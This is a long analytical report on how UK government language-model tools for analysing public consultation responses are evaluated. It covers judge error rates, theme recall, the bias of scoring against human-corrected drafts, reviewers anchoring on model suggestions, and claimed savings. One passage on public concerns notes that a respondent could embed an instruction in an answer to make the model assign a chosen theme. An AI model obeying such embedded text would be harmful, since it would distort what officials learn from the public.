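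Small error rates can have large effects because each human theme has many chances of a false match. Suppose CAT missed a theme and the judge compares it with 20 themes on CAT's list. If the judge wrongly accepts 3% of non-matching pairs, and its errors are independent, it has a 46% chance of crediting CAT with the missing theme. The judge will also reject some genuine matches, which makes CAT look worse than it is.

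*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to correct a score for both kinds of error. In this case, the expected score is:

reported recall = q₁ × true recall + (1 − q₀) × (1 − true recall)

Here q₁ is the chance that the judge credits a theme CAT found, and q₀ is the chance that it correctly marks a missing theme as missing. The paper's example uses 0.9 for q₁ and 0.7 for q₀. If CAT's judge had the same error rates, the reported average recall of 0.75 would be exactly right, but a reported 0.85 would mean a true recall of 0.92, and the worst question's 0.57 would mean a true recall of 0.45.

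The department does not publish q₀ and q₁ for its judge, so readers can't make this correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that every evaluation of this kind report both values. The department's judge builds on *MIMDE* (2024), by Francis, Esnaashari and colleagues, several of whom also helped to develop CAT. *MIMDE* recommends that people do the matching when a reliable result is important.

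### Other ways to generate themes

The department also tried blended methods, which combine language models with older software. A model split each response into points. Clustering software, or a program that looks for words occurring together, then grouped the points, and a model named each group. According to the report's summary, a "pure" method, which uses language models throughout, did better than the blended ones, but the published figures do not show this.

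| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT (language models only), final blind test | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Blended, k-means clustering | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Blended, hierarchical clustering | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Blended, density-based clustering | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Blended, word co-occurrence | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The k-means version beats CAT on all three measures. But the Department for Transport tested the blended methods early in development and does not say which responses it used, so the first row may not be comparable with the others. A fair comparison would need the pure method's score on those early tests, which is missing. The department also chose the pure method because it found its recall more consistent, thought features would be easier to add, and expected it to gain more from better models. Those are sensible reasons, but another department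 choosing a method should run the comparison again.

DECOTA, a tool from the University of Bath, is also a blended method, with two specially trained language models and a clustering step. Its developers ran it on four datasets that people had already analysed. The University of Bath reported in 2025 that DECOTA found 92% of the analysts' sub-themes and 90% of their broader themes. It took ten minutes, not including any time for people to check the results, and cost $0.82. The analysts' work took an average of 63 hours and cost about $1,575.

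DECOTA's recall looks much better than CAT's, but its developers counted matches more generously. According to *The Use of Large Language Models for Qualitative Research*, DECOTA's themes counted as matches if they were "in agreement with or complementary to" the human ones. Suppose analysts found 12 themes, and a tool reproduced eight, found something related to three others, and missed one. Its recall would be 92% if related themes counted and 67% if they didn't. If the analysts wrote "bus fares are too high for pensioners" and the tool produced "public transport is expensive", that could count as a complementary match even though it omits pensioners.

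DECOTA's evaluation has an advantage over CAT's because two researchers did the matching themselves. The Department for Transport reports that they broadly agreed on 83% to 100% of matches, depending on the dataset.

### Mapping themes from a human list

In the blind test of theme mapping, CAT used themes that people had drawn up, so omissions from a theme list of its own could not affect the result. Its F1 averaged 0.75 across the questions, ranging from 0.62 to 0.90, and its kappa was 0.71. Recall was 0.90 and precision 0.71, so CAT found most of the themes that people had assigned to a response but also added others. In live consultations, reviewers complained that it sometimes inferred too much from responses.

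CAT calculates a range for each theme by resampling the responses 1,000 times. The range shows how much the figure would vary with a different set of respondents. Because the calculation treats the labels as correct, the range does not account for extra labels, which inflate the counts of rare themes.

For example, suppose that 5% of 1,000 respondents mention noise, and that CAT finds 90% of these mentions but wrongly adds the theme to 3% of the other responses. It would report that 7.4% mentioned noise, with a range of about 5.7% to 9.0%, which excludes the true 5%. With 20,000 responses, the range would narrow to about 7.0% to 7.7%, making the wrong figure look more certain. Officials could correct it with the same formula as for the judge, if people first labelled enough responses to estimate the two error rates for that theme.

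The department had hoped to find possible errors by looking at the probability the model gave to each yes-or-no answer. But that probability was close to 100% every time, including when reviewers disagreed with the answer, so officials can't use it to choose which responses to check. The department suggests looking instead for responses where repeated runs of the model give different answers, but has not yet tested this.

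CAT ranked themes by frequency in much the same order as people did, with an average correlation of 0.86. On one transport question the correlation was only 0.51, because two-thirds of the themes were about equally common and small errors changed their order. Listing such themes in a report from most to least common would suggest differences that the data can't support.

### How errors carry over between steps

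A theme that is missing from the list can't be mapped to any response. Francis and colleagues tested models without anyone correcting the list first. They had over 1,000 people answer five mock consultation questions, such as whether to change the voting age. Twenty models, all from 2024 or earlier, each drew up a list of themes and then mapped them to the responses. The best mapping F1 was 0.45.

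The example below uses invented numbers. Suppose that people have found 12 themes in a consultation and recorded 1,300 mentions of them. In the first row, a model maps the human themes with about the same recall and precision as CAT. In the second, it uses its own list, which lacks three of the 12 themes, each with an average number of mentions. In the third, its list also contains nine themes that match none of the human ones, and it assigns each of these to 50 responses.

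| List of themes | Correct labels | All labels | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human list | 1,170 | 1,648 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Three themes missing | 878 | 1,237 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Three missing, nine extra | 878 | 1,687 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

F1 falls from 0.79 to 0.59, although the model maps equally well in all three cases. Some of the fall may not reflect mistakes by the model, since the nine extra themes could be real ones that people missed.

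If the three missing themes were rare, with only 20 mentions each, recall in the second row would be 0.86 instead of 0.68. The average would barely reflect the loss, even though the summary would still omit three of the 12 themes.

Missing themes explain only some of the low scores in *MIMDE*. Dividing a model's mapping recall by its theme recall gives a rough estimate of how well it mapped the themes it found, assuming the missing themes were about as common as the rest.

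| Model | Share of human themes found | Mapping recall | Implied recall for themes it had found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Command R+ | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Cohere's Command R+ found the most themes but was poor at assigning them to responses. A department that chose its model by theme recall alone would have picked it. Different models can do the two steps, so it makes sense to test them separately.

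Five of CAT's blind questions seem to use the same data as *MIMDE*, since the numbers of questions, participants, annotators and themes all match. On those questions, CAT mapped the human themes with an average F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.45 for GPT-4 with its own themes. CAT also used newer models and a majority vote, so the human list explains only part of that gap. When generating themes, CAT found 80% of the human ones on these questions, the same as Command R+ on its own, but its precision was lower. The two studies used different judges, but the result casts some doubt on the idea that several shuffled runs find many more themes than a single run.

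In CAT, people correct the list of themes before mapping begins so that errors in the list don't carry over. The blind evaluation tested theme generation and mapping separately, so it did not measure how errors combine across the two steps, with or without that review.

Testing a whole process is expensive because people have to label every response. Francis and colleagues spent £7,772 on their human data and £443 on a similar set of responses written by models. Models that found more themes in the human responses also tended to find more in the artificial ones, with a correlation of 0.71. For mapping, the correlation was only 0.13. Artificial responses may therefore help a department choose a model for generating themes, but not for mapping them.

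### Scoring a model against people who disagree

For eight of CAT's 11 blind questions, three crowd workers labelled each response, and a theme counted as present if at least two chose it. The workers often disagreed. In *MIMDE*, which used the same rule, all three annotators made the same decision on 81% of individual themes, but chose exactly the same set of themes for only 23% of responses.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) points out that individual people also disagree with the majority. A kappa of 0.71 therefore means little without knowing what a person would have scored. The Department for Transport reports that in the first set of crowd-worker questions, the average worker's kappa with the majority was 0.67 and CAT's was 0.69. In the second set, the worker's was 0.71 and CAT's was 0.68. CAT therefore did about as well as a single crowd worker, even though the workers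 had the advantage that their own votes helped to form the majority.

The department also compared CAT with individual coders on ten questions. On average, kappa was 0.52 between two people and 0.56 between CAT and a person. The department concludes that CAT performs comparably to human experts, but the average combines very different tests.

| Coders | Questions | Kappa between people | Kappa between CAT and people |
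|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 8 | 0.34 to 0.54 | 0.37 to 0.56 |
| Researchers, blind test on transport strategy | 1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Researchers, live survey of Kharkiv residents | 1 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

CAT's large lead on the Kharkiv survey seems to come from a live test, in which researchers corrected CAT's labels instead of starting from scratch. Without the question used in that test, average agreement is 0.49 between people and 0.51 between CAT and people. In the only blind comparison with professional researchers, CAT agreed with them less than they agreed with each other. That comparison covered 50 responses, and the researchers had an advantage because they had developed the list of themes and discussed new ones as they worked. Still, it is the closest match to how a government would otherwise do the work, and it does not support the claim that CAT is as good as experts.

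The same researchers' agreement depended heavily on whether they coded independently. When they coded one question separately, kappa was 0.77. For two other questions, each researcher coded one alone and the other researcher then reviewed 10% of the results, and kappa was 0.99. People may find it easier to accept a label than to arrive at the same one themselves.

Omar and colleagues propose a more direct test of whether a model can replace a human coder. The test requires at least three human labels for each item. It replaces one at random with the model's label and measures whether agreement within the group falls. By default, a model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%. Across 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 cases with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each model. About 100 items were often enough for the test, so a department could run it on each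 new consultation. CAT would probably pass on the eight crowd-worker questions, because it agreed with the workers slightly more than they agreed with each other.

Even if a model passed, van der Meer's argument that sensitive tasks need a plurality of human perspectives would still apply. Omar and her co-authors warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a minority of annotators. If two coders read "I'd use the bus if it felt safer at night" as a comment about crime, and a third reads it as a comment about street lighting, the majority label is crime, and a model has to choose crime every time to get full marks.

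Coders sometimes disagree for reasons other than carelessness. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) examines a case in which much of the disagreement came from stable differences between annotators, some of whom were consistently stricter than others. A department could keep each coder's labels and report, for each theme, how many responses all coders assigned to it and how many only one did.

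Agreement among coders also does not prove that they understood the respondent. Francis and colleagues could have checked this, because they asked respondents to label their own answers with themes after writing them. But they used the annotators' majority vote as the standard and did not report how often it matched the respondents' own labels.

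## Live consultations in which officials correct the model

In a live evaluation, officials running a real consultation correct the model's output, and the corrected version becomes the standard for scoring the model. This tests the model on real answers, with the people who will use it. The drawback is that the standard is partly the model's own output.

### How Consult works

The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, built Consult to analyse public consultations. In May 2025 DSIT recorded that the tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and described its steps:

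1. The model adds background on the policy to the consultation question.
2. It classifies each answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
3. It lists the themes in batches of answers, sorted by whether they agree or disagree.
4. It merges the lists and removes duplicates.
5. It rewords the themes so that they don't imply a side. In a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, for example, one theme might be "freedom of choice".
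6. It maps the themes to each answer and gives a reason for each choice.

Because the themes are neutral, the count for a theme doesn't show which side people were on. Officials need the labels from the second step for that, and these matched a senior policy adviser's judgement about 85% of the time in an early test.

Officials approve the list of themes before the mapping starts. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes this step in a Scottish Government consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Four officials read Consult's proposed list, a longer list from before the final merging, and some example answers for each theme. They discussed changes as a group, an engineer applied them, and the officials reviewed the revised list. For instance, they split a theme on "all protected characteristics" into one theme for each characteristic, because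 they knew which decisions the analysis had to inform.

The officials liked the first list but found sign-off exhausting. Each round was as hard as the last, and they felt the list had to be perfect because they could not edit it afterwards. Makinson and colleagues concluded that the process would not be sustainable for future consultations. They also point out that drawing up a list by hand is hard work, so analysts often use only a sample of the answers.

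For the mapping, reviewers see one answer at a time beside a list of themes, with Consult's choices already ticked. They change any they disagree with and save the result.

### Three evaluations

The Scottish consultation in early 2025 was Consult's first live test. It received about 2,000 responses. Six officials divided the checking, so only one person checked each answer.

The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, used Consult next. Two groups of reviewers checked Consult's mapping. The Incubator for AI summarises the results in *Insights*, a list of its publications.

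The largest test came from a Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) consultation on health and disability benefits. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to 17 questions. In the first phase, two reviewers separately checked each of 1,000 answers per question. In the second phase, one reviewer checked each of the remaining 70,738 answers.

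| Consultation | F1, Consult and reviewers | F1, between reviewers | Consult's labels left unchanged | Reviewers' labels identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish Government | 0.76 | not measured | 60% | not measured |
| Water Commission | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 | 64% to 69% | 55% |
| Work and pensions | 0.816 | 0.710 | 73% | 65% |

In both evaluations with a human baseline, agreement was higher between Consult and the reviewers than among the reviewers themselves. The Incubator for AI concludes from the DWP results that Consult's mapping is at least as good as a human process.

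### Why a shared draft favours the model

That conclusion does not follow, because the reviewers were correcting Consult's labels. When two people correct the same draft, each person's version will usually be closer to the draft than to the other's version.

If a model drafts labels for 100 answers and two reviewers independently change 30 labels each, each reviewer agrees with the draft on 70 answers. Both reviewers keep the draft label on about 49 answers and both change it on about nine, so they agree with each other on about 58 answers even if they make identical changes to all nine. The draft's agreement with each reviewer is therefore higher than the human baseline, which is the reviewers' agreement with each other, although nothing in the example makes the model a better coder than either person.

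Real reviewers tend to change the same difficult answers, which increases their agreement with each other. A very poor draft would also do worse in this comparison, because both reviewers would change most of it, often in the same way. The results therefore show that officials found most of Consult's labels acceptable, but not that officials working without a draft would have chosen the same ones.

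The figures from the Water Commission fit this pattern. One group kept Consult's labels for 64% of answers, the other for 69%, and at least one group kept them for 83%, so both kept them for about 50%. The groups disagreed on 45% of answers, including 33% where one group kept Consult's labels and the other changed them. Most of their disagreement was therefore over whether to change the labels rather than which labels to use instead.

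The government's announcement, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, contrasts the 83% with the 55% of answers on which the two groups agreed. This comparison favours Consult, which had two chances to match a group, while each group had only one. The comparable figures for Consult are its rates of agreement with each group separately, 64% and 69%.

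Another weakness of the DWP comparison is that the score of 0.710 between reviewers comes from the first phase, while Consult's score of 0.816 comes from the second. Between the phases, policy experts gave more feedback on the themes. Clearer themes would have made the second phase easier for human reviewers too, but only one person checked each answer in that phase, so there is no score between reviewers to compare with Consult's.

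An annex to the evaluation suggests how much the change of phase could matter. A campaign website had collected its own answers to three open questions, mostly about Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. The Incubator for AI evaluated these answers separately, with the same two phases:

| Phase | F1, Consult and reviewers | F1, between reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers per answer | about 0.46 and 0.42 | about 0.48 |
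| One reviewer per answer | about 0.86 | not measured |

In the first phase, which allows a like-for-like comparison, Consult scored slightly below the human baseline, although the uncertainty ranges partly overlapped. In the second phase, its score almost doubled. The evaluation does not explain the rise, but treats it as a sign that Consult may surpass the usual agreement between people. The rise could come from better themes, different reviewers or less thorough checking. Whatever the cause, the first-phase baseline is weak evidence of how well people would have agreed in the second phase.

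DSIT's early test with two policy advisers avoided some of these problems. A senior adviser supplied what they considered the correct labels. Consult matched the senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, while the two advisers did so 70% to 73% of the time. The test was small, but it suggests that that version of Consult was somewhat worse than experienced officials.

The evidence is also getting old. The Incubator for AI's list of publications up to June 2026 contains no evaluation of Consult later than September 2025. Newer models may well map themes better, but a test with the same shared draft could not show whether they do it better than people.

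### CAT's live pilots

The Department for Transport tested its tool, CAT, both blind and in live consultations, so its results give some idea of how much the design of a test affects the score. In the blind tests, CAT found 75% of the themes that people had listed and mapped themes with an F1 of 0.75. In live consultations, the department reports a recall of 0.90 for themes across 32 questions and an F1 of 0.93 for mapping across seven questions.

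Some of the difference may come from the material, since most of the blind questions came from mock consultations answered by crowd workers. But the live scores would be higher even on identical answers, because in live review an omission counts against the tool only if a reviewer notices it.

In an invented consultation with 20 themes, CAT finds 15, so its true recall is 0.75. Officials read a sample of responses, notice two of the five missing themes and add them. The approved list now has 17 themes, of which CAT found 15, so its live recall is 0.88. The three themes that nobody noticed are left out of the calculation. If the officials had read less carefully and noticed none of the missing themes, CAT's live recall would have been 1.

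Live recall is still a useful measure of how much reviewers changed. On average, about one in ten themes on the approved lists had no match in CAT's original output, so reviewing the list was worth the effort. To plan that work, the department built a model that estimates how many responses officials must read to be about 95% confident that CAT has missed no main theme. Reading that many responses does not give the same confidence about rare themes.

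The department, however, makes a formal check of the mapping optional and recommends that officials spend their time reviewing themes and interpreting the results, partly because the live F1 was high. The blind score of 0.75 is a safer guide to how many errors an unchecked mapping would contain, because the live reviewers started from CAT's labels.

### Missing themes

The approved list limits which themes the mapping can find, so it matters whether the model detects answers that fit none of them. In the Scottish evaluation, both Consult and the reviewers could label an answer "Other" if it contained a theme not on the list, or "No Reason Given" if it gave no clear reason.

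| Label | Times Consult used it | Times reviewers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 47 | 793 |
| No Reason Given | 1,086 | 723 |

Consult found at most 6% of the answers that reviewers labelled "Other", even assuming they agreed with every "Other" it assigned. In 32% of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given". This implies that Consult recorded no reason for roughly 240 answers that gave one. For someone with a minority view, this is worse than a missing count, because an official looking at the results would think there was nothing to read.

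Makinson and colleagues report that reviewers sometimes chose "Other" because they wanted a place for negative comments, which is predictable when themes are neutral, and sometimes because they overlooked a theme already on the list. The 793 labels therefore overstate the number of answers with a missing theme.

When reviewers returned to the "Other" answers, they often found themes that had been on Consult's original long list but had dropped out during the final merging or the officials' sign-off. The reviewers said they should have trusted that list more and changed it less. Human correction can therefore remove minority views as well as restore them. Makinson and colleagues suggest starting sign-off from the long list and mapping a small sample of answers, so that officials can see what the list leaves out before they approve the themes.

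A department could also have people read every answer that the model marks as giving no reason. In Scotland this would have meant reading 1,086 answers, or about seven hours' work at the reviewers' median pace of 23 seconds per answer. It would have caught about a third of the answers to which reviewers added "Other". The rest already had a different label, so officials would also need to check a random sample of the labelled answers.

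The DWP evaluation did not test whether Consult had improved at identifying answers that fit none of the listed themes, because only the reviewers could choose "None of the above". They chose it for 4.5% of answers, compared with 14% for "Other" in Scotland. The Incubator for AI takes this as reassurance that the list had not missed any common theme.

That is reasonable for common themes, although 4.5% is an average over 17 questions and the rate on a single question could have been much higher. The figure is weaker evidence about rare themes. The label "None of the above" may also have lowered the rate, because a reviewer who finds one listed theme and one unlisted theme in an answer has a clear reason to tick "Other" but might not tick "None of the above". Even 4.5% of 70,738 answers is about 3,200.

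Another risk is that DWP's themes could miss a point that people raised only in the final weeks, because DWP had to generate them before the consultation closed. After the close, one reviewer checked Consult's labels on 200 answers to each question, and F1 was 0.849. This shows that the model could still apply the listed themes to the full set of answers. But F1 is a poor test for missing themes, because a point made in 1% of answers would appear in only about two of the 200.

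### Rankings as a measure of success

The Scottish and DWP evaluations both argue that the order of the themes matters more than the exact counts, because a policy team would worry if the most common theme fell to third place, but not if its count were somewhat too low. The Scottish report gives the example of a theme counted 220 times instead of 300. The DWP report uses 280 instead of 300, a much smaller error.

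This is partly right, since two careful people will produce different counts and no method could meet a demand for exact numbers. But a ranking comes from the same counts, so if it doesn't matter whether 12% or 15% of volunteers raised a point, it is hard to see why it should matter whether that point came fourth or fifth.

For one Scottish question, Makinson and colleagues report enough detail to test the argument, including how many times Consult assigned each theme and how often reviewers added or removed it. Subtracting the removals from Consult's count gives the number of labels that reviewers kept. Dividing that number by the reviewers' final count gives Consult's recall for each theme.

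| Theme | Reviewers' count | Consult's count | Consult's labels that reviewers kept | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 329 | 277 | 259 | 0.79 |
| A | 250 | 318 | 234 | 0.94 |
| C | 142 | 109 | 107 | 0.75 |
| E | 74 | 68 | 57 | 0.77 |
| F | 71 | 53 | 42 | 0.59 |
| D | 62 | 61 | 48 | 0.77 |
| G | 57 | 41 | 36 | 0.63 |
| I | 21 | 16 | 13 | 0.62 |
| H | 12 | 11 | 11 | 0.92 |
| J | 10 | 6 | 5 | 0.50 |

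No theme moved more than one place, so Consult did very well by the evaluators' measure. But the top two themes swapped places. Consult's results would have shown ministers that A was the leading reason, by 41 mentions, when the reviewers put B ahead by 79. The report describes the top three as unchanged because they were the same three themes, although their order changed.

Large errors can also leave the ranking unchanged. Theme C would have stayed third even if Consult had counted it only 69 times instead of 142, because the next theme was far behind. Themes E, F and D had such similar counts that a few different labels could change their order, but this would not matter to anyone.

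Consult was worse at finding rarer themes. It found 83% of the mentions of the three largest themes but 69% of the mentions of the other seven. It missed half of the mentions of J, the rarest theme, though J still ranked last. H was an exception to this pattern, but both H and J had very few mentions. The true recall may be lower, because reviewers started from Consult's labels and could have overlooked the same mentions it missed.

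Similar totals can hide labelling mistakes. Consult labelled 61 answers with theme D and the reviewers ended with 62, but they had removed 13 of Consult's labels and added 14 others. If an official had clicked on D to find quotations, about one in five of the answers shown would not have belonged there.

The evaluators chose this question as an illustration because it had the fewest themes, and they say Consult did particularly well on it. On four of the six Scottish questions, one theme moved four or five places. The average theme moved about one place or less on most questions, which supports the claim that the overall picture was similar. But a respondent whose main concern fell five places might disagree that the effect was negligible.

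For DWP, the Incubator for AI repeated the ranking test on 140 themes. The themes moved by half a place on average, and only four moved more than two places. However, the test left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers to a question. The evaluators excluded them because, as they correctly note, a small change in a rare theme's count can change its rank a lot. They also argue that rare themes affect the overall interpretation less.

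On a question with 5,000 answers, this rule excludes a theme that 249 people raised. It removes almost exactly the band labelled "very few" on DSIT's later reporting scale, where most minority views lie. Because ranks at the bottom of the list are unstable, it would be better to evaluate those themes with a different measure, such as recall for each theme, than to leave them out.

In both consultations, reviewers added themes to answers more than twice as often as they removed them. They added 1,671 and removed 763 in Scotland, and added 19,047 and removed 6,498 for DWP. Consult therefore tends to assign too few themes, whereas CAT assigned too many in its blind tests. A ranking test cannot detect either tendency if it affects all themes about equally.

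### When campaigns supply most of the answers

Officials also have to decide which answers to count together. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, of which 1,769 came directly through its website, by email or by post. The other 48,345 (96%) came through four campaigns.

Two campaigns, one by the organisation Organise and one by 38 Degrees with Surfers Against Sewage, ran surveys based on the official questions. The Commission combined their answers with the direct responses where the questions matched. It considered the remaining answers separately, along with two campaigns that had not followed the questionnaire. Policy experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities individually.

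Combining campaign and direct answers to identical questions is easy to justify, since joining a campaign does not make an opinion less sincere, but it can leave direct respondents' views with a very small share of the total. One question about respondents' backgrounds drew 1,650 direct answers and 24,340 through a campaign. If an open question had the same mix, a theme that half of the direct respondents and no campaign respondents raised would appear in only 3.2% of the combined answers. It would then fall below the cut-off in DWP's ranking test, however accurately Consult mapped it.

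The Independent Water Commission notes in its summary where campaigns greatly increased the number of answers to a question. Separate theme counts for direct and campaign responses would be more informative, and software can produce them with almost no extra work once a model has mapped every answer.

DWP evaluated its campaign answers separately from the main consultation, which revealed their much lower first-phase scores. A pooled average could have hidden the difference. Reviewers agreed with each other at an F1 of only 0.48 on the campaign answers, compared with 0.71 on the main consultation. One campaign question asked how losing Personal Independence Payment would affect the respondent's life or someone they cared for. An answer may describe illness, money and family all at once, so reviewers could plausibly disagree about which themes to tick.

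### What the departments say they save

For the water consultation, the government says that Consult sorted the responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts needed 22 hours to check the results. Reviewers working at the pace of those in the other two evaluations could check roughly 3,400 to 4,200 answers in 22 hours. That fits the Independent Water Commission's statement that reviewers checked a sample.

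DSIT also describes Consult as 400 times cheaper and over 120 times quicker than people. The speed figure comes from its early test, in which the model took three minutes and people took six hours. It excludes the time officials spend on checking and sign-off, which is most of the remaining work. In the DWP evaluation the median check took 19 seconds, and at that pace the 70,738 answers in the second phase alone would have taken about 370 hours to check. A routine consultation would need far fewer checks, but the saving will depend largely on the amount of checking rather than the price of the model.

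Writing the report can require the same reading that the tool was meant to avoid. The UK government's *Digital Inclusion Action Plan* (2025) drew on a call for evidence with about 800 responses. Officials used Consult to help identify themes but also read every response in full. The Incubator for AI's evaluation found that Consult identified key themes faster, but that officials still had to read all the responses to write the full report.

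The Department for Transport estimates that CAT saves 50% to 70% of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation. It expects that using CAT for all its consultations would save £1.5 million to £4 million a year. By December 2025, CAT had analysed 200,000 responses. Users were positive about using it even for surveys with fewer than 50 responses, though the savings are larger for big consultations because some costs are fixed.

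The reported totals for Consult's savings are hard to reconcile. In July 2026, the Incubator for AI's website reported tests on 26 live consultations and savings of over half a million pounds, or about £20,000 each. The UK government's *innovation and prototyping*, an undated page from its plan for digital services, reports 38 consultations across ten departments and savings of "millions of pounds". If both are right and use the same method, the 12 additional consultations saved something like £100,000 each, which is the most a whole analysis usually costs, according to DSIT. Those consultations may have been unusually large, or the method may have changed, but neither page explains how the savings were calculated.

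### Use in late 2026 and outside criticism

Consult was still in testing in 2026. In September, DSIT was not accepting new consultations and kept a waiting list for interested officials. The UK government plans to offer the tool to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing.

As use grows, departments will have to decide how many answers people should still read. The Scottish reviewers did not want to check every answer in future, but they were not ready to rely on unchecked output. DSIT also acknowledges legal concerns about how to use AI while ensuring that someone appropriately reads and considers all responses.

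The most detailed outside assessment of Consult is Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025). The innovation charity worked with the Incubator and held 18 discussion sessions with 144 members of the public, who watched videos about Consult, discussed its risks and benefits, and answered questions. Two-thirds thought Consult would benefit the consultation process, and 10% disagreed. Fewer (45%) agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks, and 29% disagreed.

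Many participants doubted that the model could understand sarcasm, regional slang or emotional language. When asked to choose up to three safeguards, 85% chose human oversight, and they thought the share of answers to check should depend on how important the decision is. Nesta advises a new assessment if the developers ever remove human approval of the themes. Participants also wanted any claim about savings to include the costs of developing and maintaining the tool. The £240 figure for the water consultation does not include them.

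When the government announced the tool, TechRadar's *Humphrey to the rescue* raised general concerns about transparency and bias. The public worried more specifically about deliberate manipulation, which still concerned over 75% of Nesta's participants after they heard about the planned protections. For example, a respondent could write an answer that instructs the model to assign a particular theme. The Incubator replied that it would have testers try to manipulate the tool and would add safeguards against any weakness they found. Its list of publications up to June 2026 includes no results from such a test.

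## Studies of the people who check the model's work

A model's score in a live consultation depends on whether reviewers change labels that are doubtful but plausible. If they leave most of them alone, the score goes up and the errors stay in the analysis. To measure how often this happens, researchers need two groups to label the same text, one with the model's suggestions and one without.

### Crowd workers who saw suggested labels

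Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations. Most of the text came from small-group conversations in New York about the pandemic and vaccination decisions. Community workers had already drawn up a list of 20 themes for these conversations. Five people labelled each of 200 quotes, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

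One group worked unaided, and three others saw labels from GPT-4. Of these three, one saw the labels as a line of text under the quote, one saw the same line with a note that the suggestions came from AI, and one saw them as highlighted answers on the form, much like the boxes that Consult ticks in advance. The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with Llama 3.1 and with conversations from Boston.

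Some of the suggestions were questionable. One speaker praised a local organisation for its children's activities and for getting people jobs. GPT-4 suggested the label "Employers", which was meant for people whose workplace had influenced their decisions about health. The speaker had not mentioned any such influence.

The share of GPT-4's suggested labels that a majority of annotators chose was 40% when they could not see the suggestions and 81% to 87% when they could. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the rise. The share that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted the suggestions. Much of this agreement arose because all five had seen the same suggestion, so it is weaker evidence of reliable labels than analysts usually take agreement between coders to be.

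GPT-4's suggested labels did not save annotators time. They spent an average of 54 seconds on each quote without the suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though part of the difference came from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the community's concerns better, but they did no better or worse than the unaided group on test questions with clear answers.

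Schroeder and colleagues then scored the same model labels against both sets of human labels. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's corresponding scores were 0.44 and 0.79.

GPT-4's F1 rose most on rare themes, by an average of 0.38 for the eight themes that the unaided majority found in ten quotes or fewer, compared with 0.27 for the other 12. The unaided majority found four quotes in which people said they had based their decision on data. With GPT-4's suggestions, the majority found 19, which moved this theme from the least common of three personal motives to joint second. A health department using the second set of labels might well have put more effort into publishing evidence.

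The experiment shows that people's labels move towards the model's when they see its suggestions. It can't show that the labels got worse, because it had no independent set of correct answers to compare them with. Crowd workers may also be easier to sway than officials who know the subject.

### Policy experts who saw suggested topics

In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four experts in international policy assign topics to paragraphs in transcripts of long interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert worked on two transcripts, one with GPT-4's labels in view and one without, so that each transcript had one aided and one unaided version.

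| Measure | Experts unaided | Experts shown GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's precision | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4's recall | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Kappa between GPT-4 and the expert | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Words read per minute | 96 | 225 |

Unlike the crowd workers, these experts worked more than twice as fast with suggestions. They had much longer transcripts and did not have to rate each suggestion. All four agreed with GPT-4 more when they could see its labels, but the size of the increase varied widely. One expert's kappa rose only from 0.60 to 0.62, while another's rose from 0.29 to 0.84. Each expert's two scores come from different transcripts, so differences in the text may explain some of this variation.

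GPT-4's suggestions also affected an earlier step, in which the experts drew up the list of topics. Two experts started from GPT-4's list of 22 topics, and two worked from the transcripts alone. The unaided pair agreed on 27 topics, while the aided pair agreed on 12. The aided experts mostly grouped or deleted GPT-4's topics and added few of their own.

All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. Five had no counterpart on GPT-4's list, including policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping although it took up only about 6% of the transcripts they had read. If all four had started from GPT-4's list, they could easily have left it out.

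The study is small and used an old model, but this result is the more worrying of its two for consultations, because gaps in the list carry over into the mapping.

### When accepting a suggestion is right

People also accept a model's suggestions because they are correct. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) describes researchers choosing which studies to include in literature reviews. In one case, two people overlooked a relevant study of time pressure in a software team, but both models identified it. Reviewers sometimes changed their decisions after a model's explanation pointed to something they had missed. A blind test would have counted the model's answer as an error in such cases.

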